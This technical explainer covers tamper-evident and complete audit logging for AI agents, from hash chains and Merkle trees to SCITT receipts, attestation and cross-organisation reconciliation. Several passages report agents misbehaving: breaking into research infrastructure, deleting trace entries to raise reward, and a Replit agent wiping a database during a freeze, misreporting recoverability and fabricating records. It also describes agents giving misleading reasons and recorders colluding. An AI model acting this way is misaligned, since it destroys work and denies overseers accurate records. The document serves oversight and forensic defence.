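An investigator can sometimes correct a bad clock afterwards. B and C both logged the order and C's reply to it:

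1. B sent the order at *t*₁ = 14:03:22.410 on its own clock.
2. C received it at *t*₂ = 14:03:32.460 on C's clock.
3. C replied at *t*₃ = 14:03:32.500 on C's clock.
4. B received the reply at *t*₄ = 14:03:22.560 on its own clock.

A message can't arrive before it is sent, so C's clock must be ahead of B's by at most *t*₂ − *t*₁, or 10.050 seconds, and by at least *t*₃ − *t*₄, or 9.940 seconds. The midpoint, 9.995 seconds, is within 0.055 seconds of the true value. Subtracting the midpoint from C's timestamps correctly places the catalogue page before the order. This works only if C's clock did not change much in between and both companies logged both messages.

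### Causal order

The investigator could also have put these events in order without trusting either clock. Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defines when one event "happened before" another. An earlier step in a single process happened before a later one, and sending a message happened before receiving it. If X happened before Y and Y happened before Z, then X happened before Z.

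In the example, C sent the catalogue page before B received it, and B received it before sending the order, so the page came before the order, whatever the timestamps show. To establish this sequence, the investigator needs B's entries for both receiving the page and sending the order.

Lamport also showed how computers could number their events to follow this order. Each computer keeps a counter, adds one for every event and includes the current number in every message. The recipient sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the message's. If C's counter is at 3 when B's order arrives with the number 7, C numbers the order's arrival 8. An effect therefore always has a higher number than its cause. But a higher number doesn't prove that one event caused another, since unrelated events are numbered too. Later researchers solved this with vector clocks, which keep a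 separate counter for each participant and can be used to tell when neither of two events could have affected the other.

Neither MCP nor A2A requires such counters. The parent IDs in W3C's header and in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's records show part of the order of events, because a request must begin before the work it sets off, but they don't show the order of events on separate branches.

In one example in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00. In another, with the same trace-id, the user grants permission to write to the calendar at 10:02. The examples probably weren't meant to form one sequence, but if they came from a real log, an auditor would have to work out whether the agent had acted without permission or one of the clocks was wrong. The auditor couldn't tell from the links between the two records, because the records have different parents.

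The cancelled pump order raises the same question. According to the logs, the buyer cancelled at 14:03:10 and B's agent placed the order 12 seconds later. No message about the cancellation had reached B or C, so there is no causal link between the two events, and the investigator can tell which came first only from the clocks at A and B. If A's clock was 15 seconds slow and B's was correct, the buyer cancelled at 14:03:25, three seconds after the order was placed. To rule this out, the investigator would need a record of how far each clock could have been from the true time, and few logs include one.

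## Making later changes to a log detectable

An investigator can often correct for a bad clock, but not for an entry that somebody has secretly rewritten. Suppose B's log shows that its agent received a job for 40 pumps and ordered 400. B's staff would have a strong motive to change the 400 before anyone asked to see the log, and nothing can stop them from editing files on their own machines. Cryptography can only make the edit detectable to someone who checks. The simplest methods detect changes made by an intruder or a careless employee, but detecting changes made by B itself requires help from outside the company.

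### Hash chains

In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Sharif's format, for example, uses a hash function called SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes:

prev_hash(*N*) = SHA-256(record(*N* − 1))

Before hashing, the software puts each record into a standard form, with fixed spacing and order of fields, so that everyone gets the same result from the same record. Three entries in B's log might look like this, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters:

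| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job from A: 40 pumps | none | `9c1e` |
| 2 | Order to C: 400 pumps | `9c1e` | `41d7` |
| 3 | Payment to C | `41d7` | `e0b2` |

If someone changes "400" to "40", entry 2 gets a different hash, say `7fa3`. Entry 3 still contains `41d7`, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

But B holds the whole chain, so it can put `7fa3` into entry 3 and recompute the hashes from there to the end of the log, and every link will match again. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Python prototype took about 48 microseconds to write each chained entry. At that speed, B could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute. Signing the entries doesn't prevent this either, because B has the signing key and can sign the new versions.

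B could also delete entries from the end of the log. If it deletes entries 2 and 3, entry 1 is still a valid chain. Sharif wants each session to end with a closing entry that contains a hash of the whole session. But an agent that crashes never writes a closing entry, so a log that B had cut short could pass for the log of a crashed agent.

The remedy is for someone else to hold a recent hash. Each hash depends on all the entries before it, so if B had sent `e0b2` to C along with the payment, B could not later change or remove any of the three entries without creating a mismatch with C's copy. In the 1990s the company Surety began printing a weekly hash in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*, where none of its customers could alter it. Sharif suggests storing the session's hash in a separate append-only system. His format can also include a token from a time-stamping authority,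 a service that signs a hash together with the current time.

Bindschaedler and colleagues add a link between companies' logs. When one agent delegates to another, the second agent's entry includes the hash of the first agent's. B's entry 1 would then contain the hash of A's record of the request, so if A later changed its 40 to 400, its record would no longer match the hash in B's log.

Some later changes are legitimate, such as deleting personal data when the law requires it. Sharif's format replaces a deleted entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original's hash, so the next link can still match. The chain no longer protects anything else in the tombstone, including the stated reason for the deletion. B could therefore replace entry 2 with a tombstone that cites privacy law. An investigator would know that an entry had been there, but not that it contained the number 400.

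### Keys that protect earlier entries

An intruder who takes over B's server can do whatever B's software can, including signing entries. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee (1997), in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, limited the damage by having the software keep changing its secret key. The software uses the current key to compute a message authentication code for each entry, a short value that nobody can produce without the key. At the end of each short period it hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old one:

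*K*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*K*ᵢ)

Reversing the hash is infeasible, so an intruder who breaks in at 15:00 can use the current key to forge entries from then on, but can't recover the key that protected the order at 14:03. A verifier who keeps the first key on another machine can derive all the later ones and check every entry. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier entries. That would matter a lot for agents, whose logs may contain whole conversations.

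The agent itself may be the intruder. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure. An agent that reached the log server there would have been in the same position as a human hacker. Forward integrity would protect whatever the harness had recorded before the agent reached the server.

The scheme has some practical weaknesses. Erasing a key is hard because a backup or machine snapshot may contain a copy. In a simple version of the scheme, an intruder can also delete the latest entries, so the verifier needs to know how many to expect. The scheme also gives C little protection against B, because B could forge the entire log if it kept a copy of the first key. B could give that key to C instead, but the same key both creates and checks the codes, so C could then forge B's entries.

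### Merkle trees

A hash chain is also awkward for outsiders to check. Suppose C holds a recent hash of B's log and wants to confirm an old entry. B would have to hand over every later entry up to that hash, including its orders for other customers. At 512 bytes an entry, the size in Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype, a million entries would take about half a gigabyte.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much smaller. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash remains, the root. For a log of eight entries, numbered from 0, the tree looks like this:

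```
                     root
               /              \
         h0123                  h4567
        /     \                /     \
     h01       h23          h45       h67
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   h0   h1   h2   h3      h4   h5   h6   h7
```

Here `h3` is the hash of entry 3, `h23` is the hash of `h2` and `h3` together, and so on. Suppose entry 3 is the order for 400 pumps. To prove that it is in the log, B gives C the entry and three hashes: `h2`, `h01` and `h4567`. C then does the following:

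1. It hashes the entry to get `h3`.
2. It hashes `h2` with `h3` to get `h23`.
3. It hashes `h01` with `h23` to get `h0123`.
4. It hashes `h0123` with `h4567` and compares the result with the root it already holds.

This is an inclusion proof, and it doesn't reveal any of the other seven entries to C. If B had changed the 400 to 40, `h3` and every hash above it would be different.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

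C also needs to know that B only ever adds to the log. Suppose C saved the root, `h0123`, when the log had four entries. Now the log has eight, and B sends C the new root and `h4567`. C hashes `h0123` and `h4567` together, and if the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. This is called a consistency proof. It takes a few more hashes when the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the tree, but Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* gives a method that never needs more than 21 for a log of 1,048,576 entries. It also specifies a different byte in front of the data when hashing an entry than when hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

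### Certificate Transparency

Merkle trees already protect the web. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks a certificate signed by a certification authority to confirm that it has reached the real site. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued themselves certificates for websites including Google's. A site's owner had no reliable way to find out about such a certificate.

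Certificate Transparency gives owners a place to look. As Laurie and colleagues describe it, the process goes like this:

1. The authority submits each certificate to one or more public logs, which use Merkle trees.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
3. The website sends the timestamp to the browser, which can reject certificates that lack one.
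4. Monitors read every new entry. A bank, or a company working for it, can look for certificates that it never requested.
5. Auditors request inclusion and consistency proofs to check that the log has kept its promises and has not rewritten anything.

The log doesn't detect bad certificates, so the system depends on domain owners checking the log. There is also a delay, because the log first signs a promise to add a certificate within a set period and adds it later. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate could be in use for up to twice that period before anyone could see it in the log.

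Certificate authorities take part because browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without the timestamps. No one yet enforces logging for AI agents in this way, but a supplier could. If C refused every order without proof of logging, B would have a good commercial reason to keep a log. But B's orders are less public than website certificates, so companies might register only hashes of them.

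### SCITT: statements and receipts

The IETF has generalised this design under the name SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. The main document is by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. (Henk Birkholz also co-wrote two of the agent drafts discussed earlier.) The pump order could use SCITT as follows:

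1. **Signed statement.** B's gateway signs a statement that it has sent C an order for 400 pumps. The statement names B as the issuer and also gives a subject, for which B could use the task's trace identifier.
2. **Registration.** B submits the statement to a transparency service run by another company, T. The service verifies the signature, applies its published registration policy and adds the statement to its log.
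3. **Receipt.** T returns a signed inclusion proof. For the eight-entry log above, it would contain the size of the log, the position of the statement and three hashes. C can check it without contacting T.

Unlike a Certificate Transparency log, T may not issue the receipt until it has registered the statement.

B's signature alone makes it hard for B to disown the statement. The receipt adds evidence that the statement was in T's log by a certain time, so B can't write a more convenient version months later and pass it off as the original. The receipt doesn't show when B wrote the statement, and T may not register statements in the order B signed them. An investigator should therefore check how soon after the event B registered the statement. A statement about what happened at 14:03 is much better evidence if B registered it at 14:04 than if B registered it after C complained.

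If companies A, B and C each register their statements under the same subject, an investigator could collect all of them. The statements may conflict. For example, B can register that it ordered 40 pumps and C that it received an order for 400. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues leave readers to decide whom to believe. If B finds a mistake in its own statement, it registers a correction, and both versions stay in the log.

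The log is not quite permanent. If someone steals T's signing key, T may roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key. C would therefore be wise to keep its own copies of the statements and receipts it cares about.

### When a log shows different histories

T might also help B cheat by keeping two versions of its log, one with an order for 400 pumps and another with an order for 40, and showing the first to C and the second to an auditor. This is called equivocation. Each version has its own root, so every proof passes when the reader checks it against the matching root.

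C and the auditor can find out whether T has shown them different versions of the log by comparing the signed roots they received. If T has signed two different roots for a log of the same size, the two signatures are proof of misconduct. This only works if somebody makes the comparison. Laurie and colleagues call the idea "gossip" but don't specify how to do it, and they conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

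Independent witnesses can compare roots instead. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. Any two groups of four have at least three members in common, so T would need three dishonest witnesses to get both versions accepted. If readers required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough.

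B can also register the same statement with several transparency services, so that a single dishonest service can't hide it. Laurie and colleagues similarly recommend using timestamps from different logs for certificates, to make collusion between an authority and a log less effective. SCITT allows a statement to carry several receipts but doesn't require readers to check more than one, and an auditor who checks only one gains nothing from the others.

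### Where the standards stand

SCITT is much further along in standardisation than the formats for agent logs. Its architecture became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, in June 2026. The receipt format, which Steele, Birkholz and colleagues (2026) define in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, was published the same month. *SCRAPI* (2026), which specifies a standard web interface for submitting statements and collecting receipts, was still a draft in May.

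Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues limited the architecture's scope to software supply chains, where a typical statement might list the components of a program. The format can hold any content, but A, B and C would still need to agree on what a statement about an agent's action should contain. Several drafts from 2026 propose an answer:

- Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, defines a statement that records what an agent did. The sixth revision is dated 24 November, and it was still an individual proposal that no working group had adopted.
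- Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, makes the agent's operator the issuer and has an independent "evidence custodian" run the transparency service. This version was due to expire in October.
- *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) proposes a receipt for each action, and aims to be explicit about what such a receipt does and does not prove.
- Kuehlewind and Birkholz use SCITT for the transparency log in their auditing architecture.

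Overlapping proposals are normal at this stage, but with so many of them, two companies could both use SCITT and still be unable to interpret each other's statements.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and measured a system for agents that combines several of these methods. Their Agent Flight Recorder, published in September 2026, is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. It records each action from the model's proposal to the result and links the entries in a hash chain. It also collects them into groups, called epochs, of typically 100 entries. For each epoch *t* it computes a Merkle root *M*ₜ and combines this with the value from the previous epoch:

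*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

The symbol ‖ joins the two values before hashing. The recorder then publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and no single company can easily rewrite. This is called anchoring. The blockchain stores the 32-byte value, a pointer to the previous value, the time and the sender's address, but none of the log's contents. If B deleted a whole epoch, the next anchor would still point to that epoch's value, and B would have no records to match it.

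The overhead is small for an agent that already waits seconds for its language model. In tests with 10,000 simulated actions, the full system typically took 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for plain logging. (The paper's abstract describes the 48 as added time, but it is the total.) About one entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing an epoch and signing the anchor. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per entry.

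The cost of anchoring depends mainly on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation that 100 anchors used on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices. They estimated that anchoring 100,000 entries in epochs of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a "layer 2" network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in batches. Actual fees could differ considerably.

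To test detection, they tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The table gives the share of attempts that each version of the system detected:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With blockchain anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Substitute an alternative history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

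The hash chain missed only changes to the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. That was one of the ten positions tested, so the 90% isn't a rate to expect in practice. The 100% for edits with Merkle trees should also be read with caution, because the edits, deletions and swaps in these tests left the stored hashes unchanged, whereas B would recompute them. The alternative history is closest to what B would do, and only the blockchain anchors exposed it.

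Even then, B can rewrite any entries it has not yet anchored. An agent that takes one action per second fills a 100-entry epoch in 100 seconds. Reducing the epoch to ten entries would shorten that time to ten seconds and raise the estimated layer 2 cost to about $23 per 100,000 entries. But B could also delay its anchors, and only someone monitoring them would notice.

### A blockchain or an ordinary transparency log?

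Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the five options they compare, only a blockchain doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. With a transparency log, for example, A and C would both have to accept T. The argument is reasonable, but their experiments don't test it, because they include no system anchored in anything other than a blockchain. They accept that a transparency log or a time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for companies that already share an auditor.

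Even with a blockchain, the parties need some prior agreement. A and C have to know which blockchain address belongs to B's recorder. Otherwise B could anchor two histories from two addresses and later reveal only the convenient one. The paper's solution is for operators to publish their addresses, for example in a signed document. The blockchain also holds only hashes, so the parties need a way to obtain the entries. Companies that can agree on addresses and access to entries could probably agree on a log as well.

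The blockchain's advantages are that everyone normally sees the same history, so readers don't need separate witnesses, and that the anchors would survive if T went out of business. However, many layer 2 networks rely on a single operator to order transactions, and an outage at that operator can delay anchors, although users may be able to submit them directly through Ethereum.

For the pump order, a transparency log with independent witnesses seems better than a blockchain. A has a contract with B, and B has one with C, so both contracts could name the same log. A blockchain is more useful to organisations that have never dealt with each other, such as OpenAI and Services Australia before June 2026. If OpenAI had been anchoring its agents' logs on one, the agency could have asked for the entries in September and checked that nobody had changed them since June, though a public log with witnesses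 would have allowed the same check. T could also anchor its own root on a blockchain once a day. At the paper's layer 2 prices, each anchoring would cost less than a cent and cover all of T's customers.

### False and missing entries

Like signatures, all these methods protect whatever the recorder wrote, whether or not it was correct. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements, and can register some statements while withholding others. Bindschaedler and colleagues also explicitly say that they do not aim to guarantee completeness. If their recorder drops an entry before closing an epoch, the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

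## Finding entries that are missing or false

An unbroken chain can therefore lack the one entry an investigator needs. B's log might omit the order for 400 pumps, or give a false account of it, for four quite different reasons:

| Reason | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The logging software failed | B's gateway lost its connection to the log store | A gap in the numbering, or a fall in volume |
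| Nobody had set it up to log that event | B logs new orders but not changes to existing ones | Another system's record of the same event |
| The agent could write to its own log | The agent deleted the entry | A recorder that the agent can't reach |
| The operator edited or withheld entries | B removed the order before handing over the log | C's records |

The two best-documented cases are both faults in logging software, and neither company's own alerts caught them.

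### Two logging faults

OpenAI gives its API customers an audit log of changes to their accounts, such as the creation of an API key. For about three months, some of these logs were incomplete. In an incident report, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had split a large service into smaller ones in November 2025. One of the new services lacked the correct value for a setting it needed to publish audit events, so its events disappeared.

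OpenAI's alerts did not detect the problem because an unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alert for a fall in the number of events. A customer noticed it first. OpenAI opened an incident at 4.47 pm Pacific time on 19 February 2026 and deployed a fix at 7.04 pm, just over two hours later.

Recovering the lost events was harder. The fault affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of keys and users. OpenAI began rebuilding the entries from other data, but it could not recover who had made each change or from which network address. If a thief had created a key in January, the restored log would show that the key was created but not who created it. For six types of event, OpenAI could restore only the latest update to each item.

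OpenAI has since made publishing errors visible to its engineers, added alerts for drops in each type of event, and begun storing a second copy of the responsible person's identity in its main database. It also suggested that affected customers check their own identity and change records.

Users could trigger the fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot on purpose. Normally, when Copilot summarised a file, the customer's audit log showed that it had accessed the file for that user. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* is a first-hand account by Zack Korman, the security company's chief technology officer. On 4 July 2025, while testing a product that relied on the log, he found by accident that the log did not show the access if he asked Copilot to leave out the link to the file.

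Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would follow on 17 August. The company rated the flaw "important", gave it no public vulnerability number and told him it did not plan to inform customers. According to heise's *AI assistant* (2025), another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024. Some customers' logs may therefore have been incomplete for a year.

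Microsoft does not appear to have published the cause. The symptom suggests that the software wrote the log entry when it produced a link, not when it read the file, but this is a guess. An alert for a drop in log volume would probably have missed the problem, because Copilot still logged ordinary requests.

### Events that nobody set out to record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports another kind of gap in the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness refused them and asked for a single call, but it recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. It also left out calls with an argument it rejected. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 logs lacked calls for these reasons.

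Everything in those logs was true, but a gap like this could hide the cause of an error. Suppose B's model tried to place two orders at once, for 40 and 360 pumps, and the harness rejected them. The model might then combine them into one order for 400. The log would contain only that order, so an investigator would not know that the harness had prompted the change.

An entry can also exist but contain too little to be useful. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately whether a log has an entry for each important action and whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. An entry with only a hash of the order would count as present but might not have enough detail.

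### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

Agents sometimes tamper with their own records. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites experiments in which agents deleted events from their traces when asked, and did so unasked when it increased their reward. AI Investigations, a website for people who investigate AI incidents, describes a July 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data, and fabricated records. The site found no published investigation of the case. It advises investigators to find out whether an agent could write to its own record.

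Dai and colleagues built a recorder that a coding agent's harness could not alter:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply.
2. Another component logs every program that starts and every file that changes.
3. Both write to a ledger using credentials that the harness doesn't have. In the strictest tests, the harness could reach the outside world only through the proxy.
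4. Software compares the ledger with the harness's own log in both directions. Anything only in the ledger is an omission, and anything only in the harness's log is an invention or an alteration.

The next test used a harness altered to omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and to invent a sentence in 14 others. The harness's own hash chain passed all 28 logs, but the comparison caught every one. In a harder test, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no inventions in 84 untouched logs. Reading the logs worked much less well. The AI model that best distinguished altered logs from clean ones found about half of the alterations, and a panel of people found just over a third.

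Logging only the conversation with the model is not enough to find false entries, because a result can be changed before the model receives it. In 14 further runs, the researchers changed failing test results to passes before they reached the model or the harness's log. The proxy recorded the false passes too, but the other component had logged how the test program actually ended, which exposed all 11 runs in which a test had failed. Similarly, if B's harness gave its model a false minimum order of 400 for C, the log of model traffic would contain the same false figure, and only C's catalogue would contradict it.

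None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They tested the method on short coding tasks, so it is less clear how well it would work for a purchase lasting several days.

### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and alerts

If the entries in B's gateway log go from 211 to 213, an investigator can tell that entry 212 is missing. In Theodoro's simulations, a range estimated from such gaps contained the true total of actions 94% of the time when the log lost entries one at a time, but never when it lost 12 consecutive actions at once. The range also almost never contained the true total when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, because those actions never received an entry number.

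Missing entries at the end of a log leave no gap either. Regular heartbeat entries can solve this problem:

1. Every minute, B's gateway writes an entry with the current time, the number of entries so far and the latest hash, even if nothing else has happened.
2. It immediately sends a copy to somebody outside B.
3. The recipient raises an alarm if a heartbeat is late or the count has fallen.
4. When B hands over its log, an investigator checks it against the heartbeats.

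*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging package that could work this way. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, hopes to fund it with a service that stores the count and the latest hash for customers. B would then have at most a minute in which to remove an entry unnoticed. But B could still program its gateway never to write certain entries, and the numbering would continue without a gap.

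Heartbeats should also follow the same path as real entries. If OpenAI's central logging system had written them, they would have kept arriving while the misconfigured service published nothing. Alerts for each type of event are better at finding such faults than alerts on total volume, because a rare type can disappear without much effect on the total. But they work poorly for very rare events, because if a company deletes two keys a year, a month without deletions is normal. The company could instead have a test account create and delete a key every hour, and check that both events reach the log.

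A stricter approach is to block an action until its entry is safely stored. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests a gateway that stores each decision before returning it and returns an error if it can't. In 70 runs with crashes, network failures and full disks, the gateway handled 155,946 requests, and every decision it returned was in the log. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before writing them to disk, crashes erased the entries for seven decisions that clients had already received, yet every hash chain still passed its check.

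On Shaw's laptop, one customer could make about 58 decisions per second this way, which is probably enough for buying pumps. The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client, so some of the actions it lists as permitted may never have happened. By default, the product lets an action proceed if the gateway doesn't respond, and leaves a marker to show that there was no decision. B would have to change that setting to get the full guarantee.

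### Remote attestation of the recorder

All of these measures depend on what B's recorder does, and B could replace it with a version that omits awkward orders. Remote attestation gives C evidence of which software B's machine is running. The IETF's *RFC 9334* defines an architecture for it called RATS, with three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier assesses the evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. For the pump order, it could work as follows:

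1. B's machine contains a security chip. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to the chip's registers. The final values depend on everything it loaded.
2. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, which is a new random number.
3. The chip signs the register values and the nonce with a key that B can't extract.
4. The verifier compares the values with those expected from the approved recorder and signs a result.
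5. C checks the result before accepting B's order.

The nonce prevents B from reusing evidence from last month. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, also has the chip sign a hash of the action's recorded outcome, which ties the entry to the state of the machine. In a small test, the check accepted a valid entry, flagged a changed register (which stood in for a swapped model), and rejected old evidence and a forged outcome. But Sokolov used a software imitation of the chip, so the test doesn't show whether real hardware would withstand an attack by its owner. Verifiers can also have faults. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a weakness in how an open-source verifier's example schemes handle the nonce.

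B could also run the recorder in a trusted execution environment, which *AI Identity* (2026) describes as a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data while a program runs. This would make it harder for B's staff to steal the signing key or change the recorder after it starts.

Attestation can show that B was running the approved recorder, but not that every order passed through it or that the approved version records everything. OpenAI's misconfigured service could have passed an attestation check that didn't cover its settings. C must also trust the chip's manufacturer and the verifier.

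### Comparing both sides' records

C has to rely much less on B's recorder if C keeps records too. Accountants use the term reconciliation for comparing separate accounts of the same transactions. Suppose A's log contains a request to B for 40 pumps and C's contains an order from B for 400. To place the error, B's log must contain the request as it arrived and the order as it left, with the actual quantities and an identifier that links them:

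| A sent | B received | B sent | C received | Where the quantity changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 400 | 400 | Inside B |
| 40 | 400 | 400 | 400 | Between A and B, unless one of their entries is false |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 400 | Between B and C, unless one of their entries is false |
| 40 | No entry | No entry | 400 | Unknown |

Encrypted connections detect changes to a message in transit, so if B's entry for what it received doesn't match A's entry for what it sent, probably either somebody's software misread the message or somebody's entry is false. Signed messages can help show which. If A's agent signs its request and B keeps the original, neither company can later change the quantity without the other being able to prove it. B should also return a signed acknowledgement that repeats the quantity, so that it can't deny having received a request for 40. B and C would do the same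 for the order.

If the quantity changed inside B, the investigator also needs the entries for the tool call as the model wrote it and the order as the harness sent it. If the tool call was for 40 and the order was for 400, that would point to a bug in the harness. The model provider, M, may be able to confirm the model's output, but only if it has kept the data. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched their ledger exactly.

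Companies can also reconcile whole logs routinely, without waiting for a dispute. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an agent whose signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Reconciliation finds the discrepancy, but explaining it can take more evidence. Zhao recommends that every operator name a "second writer" for each important type of action and regularly compare the two records.

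Disproving a claim is easier than proving it. If a company claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends, one sent email missing from a complete list of approvals refutes the claim. To support the claim, an auditor also has to rule out unrecorded emails.

Two incomplete records can even help estimate how many actions both missed. Suppose that B's gateway log missed some orders during an outage, and its current order list omits any that staff have since deleted. In one month, 120 orders appear in both, 60 only in the log and 10 only in the list. If the two records miss orders independently, the estimated number missing from both is

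10 × 60 / 120 = 5.

Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Theodoro tested a version on recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging system. The method's estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing problems on the laptop, and counting those as failures would leave it unclear whether the method met the study's 90% target. The method depends heavily on having two different kinds of record. When it used only the two logs that lost entries in the same outages, its range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

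An auditor can use an estimate like this to detect that B's log is incomplete, but not to determine whether the pump order is one of the missing entries. The estimate can also be wrong without any warning. In one simulation, the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the other record couldn't show, and the estimated range contained the true value only 19% of the time.

### HANSARD and the colluding recorder

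Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, combine several of these measures in a design published in August 2026. They assume that the suspects produce the record, and they consider three kinds of adversary:

- **An external attacker** plants instructions in content that agents read.
- **An anticipating agent** expects an investigation and gives misleading reasons for its actions, or spreads a harmful act across several agents.
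- **A colluding recorder** omits, reorders or invents entries.

Their seven requirements follow from these threats. Agents must not be able to influence what is recorded, and the record must show when entries have been left out or changed. Investigators must use evidence to work out what influenced what, then test their conclusions by replay. Their findings must remain informative even when several agents could each have caused the harm, and must state their basis and likely error. The record must work across organisations without exposing trade secrets, and must support live monitoring and later investigation.

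HANSARD places recorders at five points: calls to a model, calls to a tool, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each channel has its own sequence numbers. Before the system starts, its operator signs and publishes a list of what it will record and which channels it knows it can't cover. This list is particularly useful because, if B had promised to log every order, an order missing from the log would break that promise, and B could not say afterwards that it had never planned to log orders.

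The strength of the evidence limits what an investigator may conclude:

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the trace | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | A sealed record from one recorder, with checks for changes and omissions | What the record contains |
| E2 | E1, plus replays with parts of the run removed | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent recorders in different organisations' domains | Which person or organisation was involved |

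For pumps, E2 could mean replaying the order without the catalogue page. E3 would require records from C or A as well as B. The rule is sensible when B blames somebody else, but it seems too strict when B's own log shows that B made the mistake, because B has little reason to invent evidence against itself. E2 may also be impossible if M has changed or withdrawn the model.

To detect an act spread across several agents, Sardianos and colleagues compare the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing each one:

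ρ = (*v*(all) − Σ *v*(each)) / *v*(all)

Here *v* is roughly the probability that removing an agent, or a group of them, would have prevented the harm. Suppose B has two interchangeable sourcing agents, and each would place the order if the other didn't. Removing one wouldn't prevent the order, but removing both would, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, and the investigator can see that the combination caused the harm. If A's agent passes the job to a single agent at B, removing either of those agents would prevent the order, so ρ = (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. But companies often run spare agents for reliability, and these would also produce a high ρ.

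Sardianos and colleagues describe their proposal as an architecture, not a system, and report no experiments. They have not tested ρ against cases with a known cause or measured the overhead of recording at all five points.

They argue that a colluding recorder can't be defeated within one "trust domain", and that only inconsistencies with records in another can expose it. Zhao gives a proof that supports much of this. Two different versions of events could leave B with identical records. In one, B's agent placed only authorised orders. In the other, it also placed an unauthorised order that B never recorded. No test of B's records can distinguish the two versions, however good B's signatures and hash chains are.

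However, the argument depends on what counts as another domain. Dai and colleagues' ledger exposed a dishonest harness even though the same operator ran both, because the harness couldn't alter the ledger. The test is whether the colluder controls both records, rather than whether they belong to different companies. An independent security team inside B could expose a dishonest purchasing team, but B's management might be able to overrule both. An attested recorder might also resist tampering by its owner, although C would then be relying on the chip's manufacturer, which is arguably another domain. Physical evidence, such as 400 pumps in a warehouse, can also be hard to explain away.

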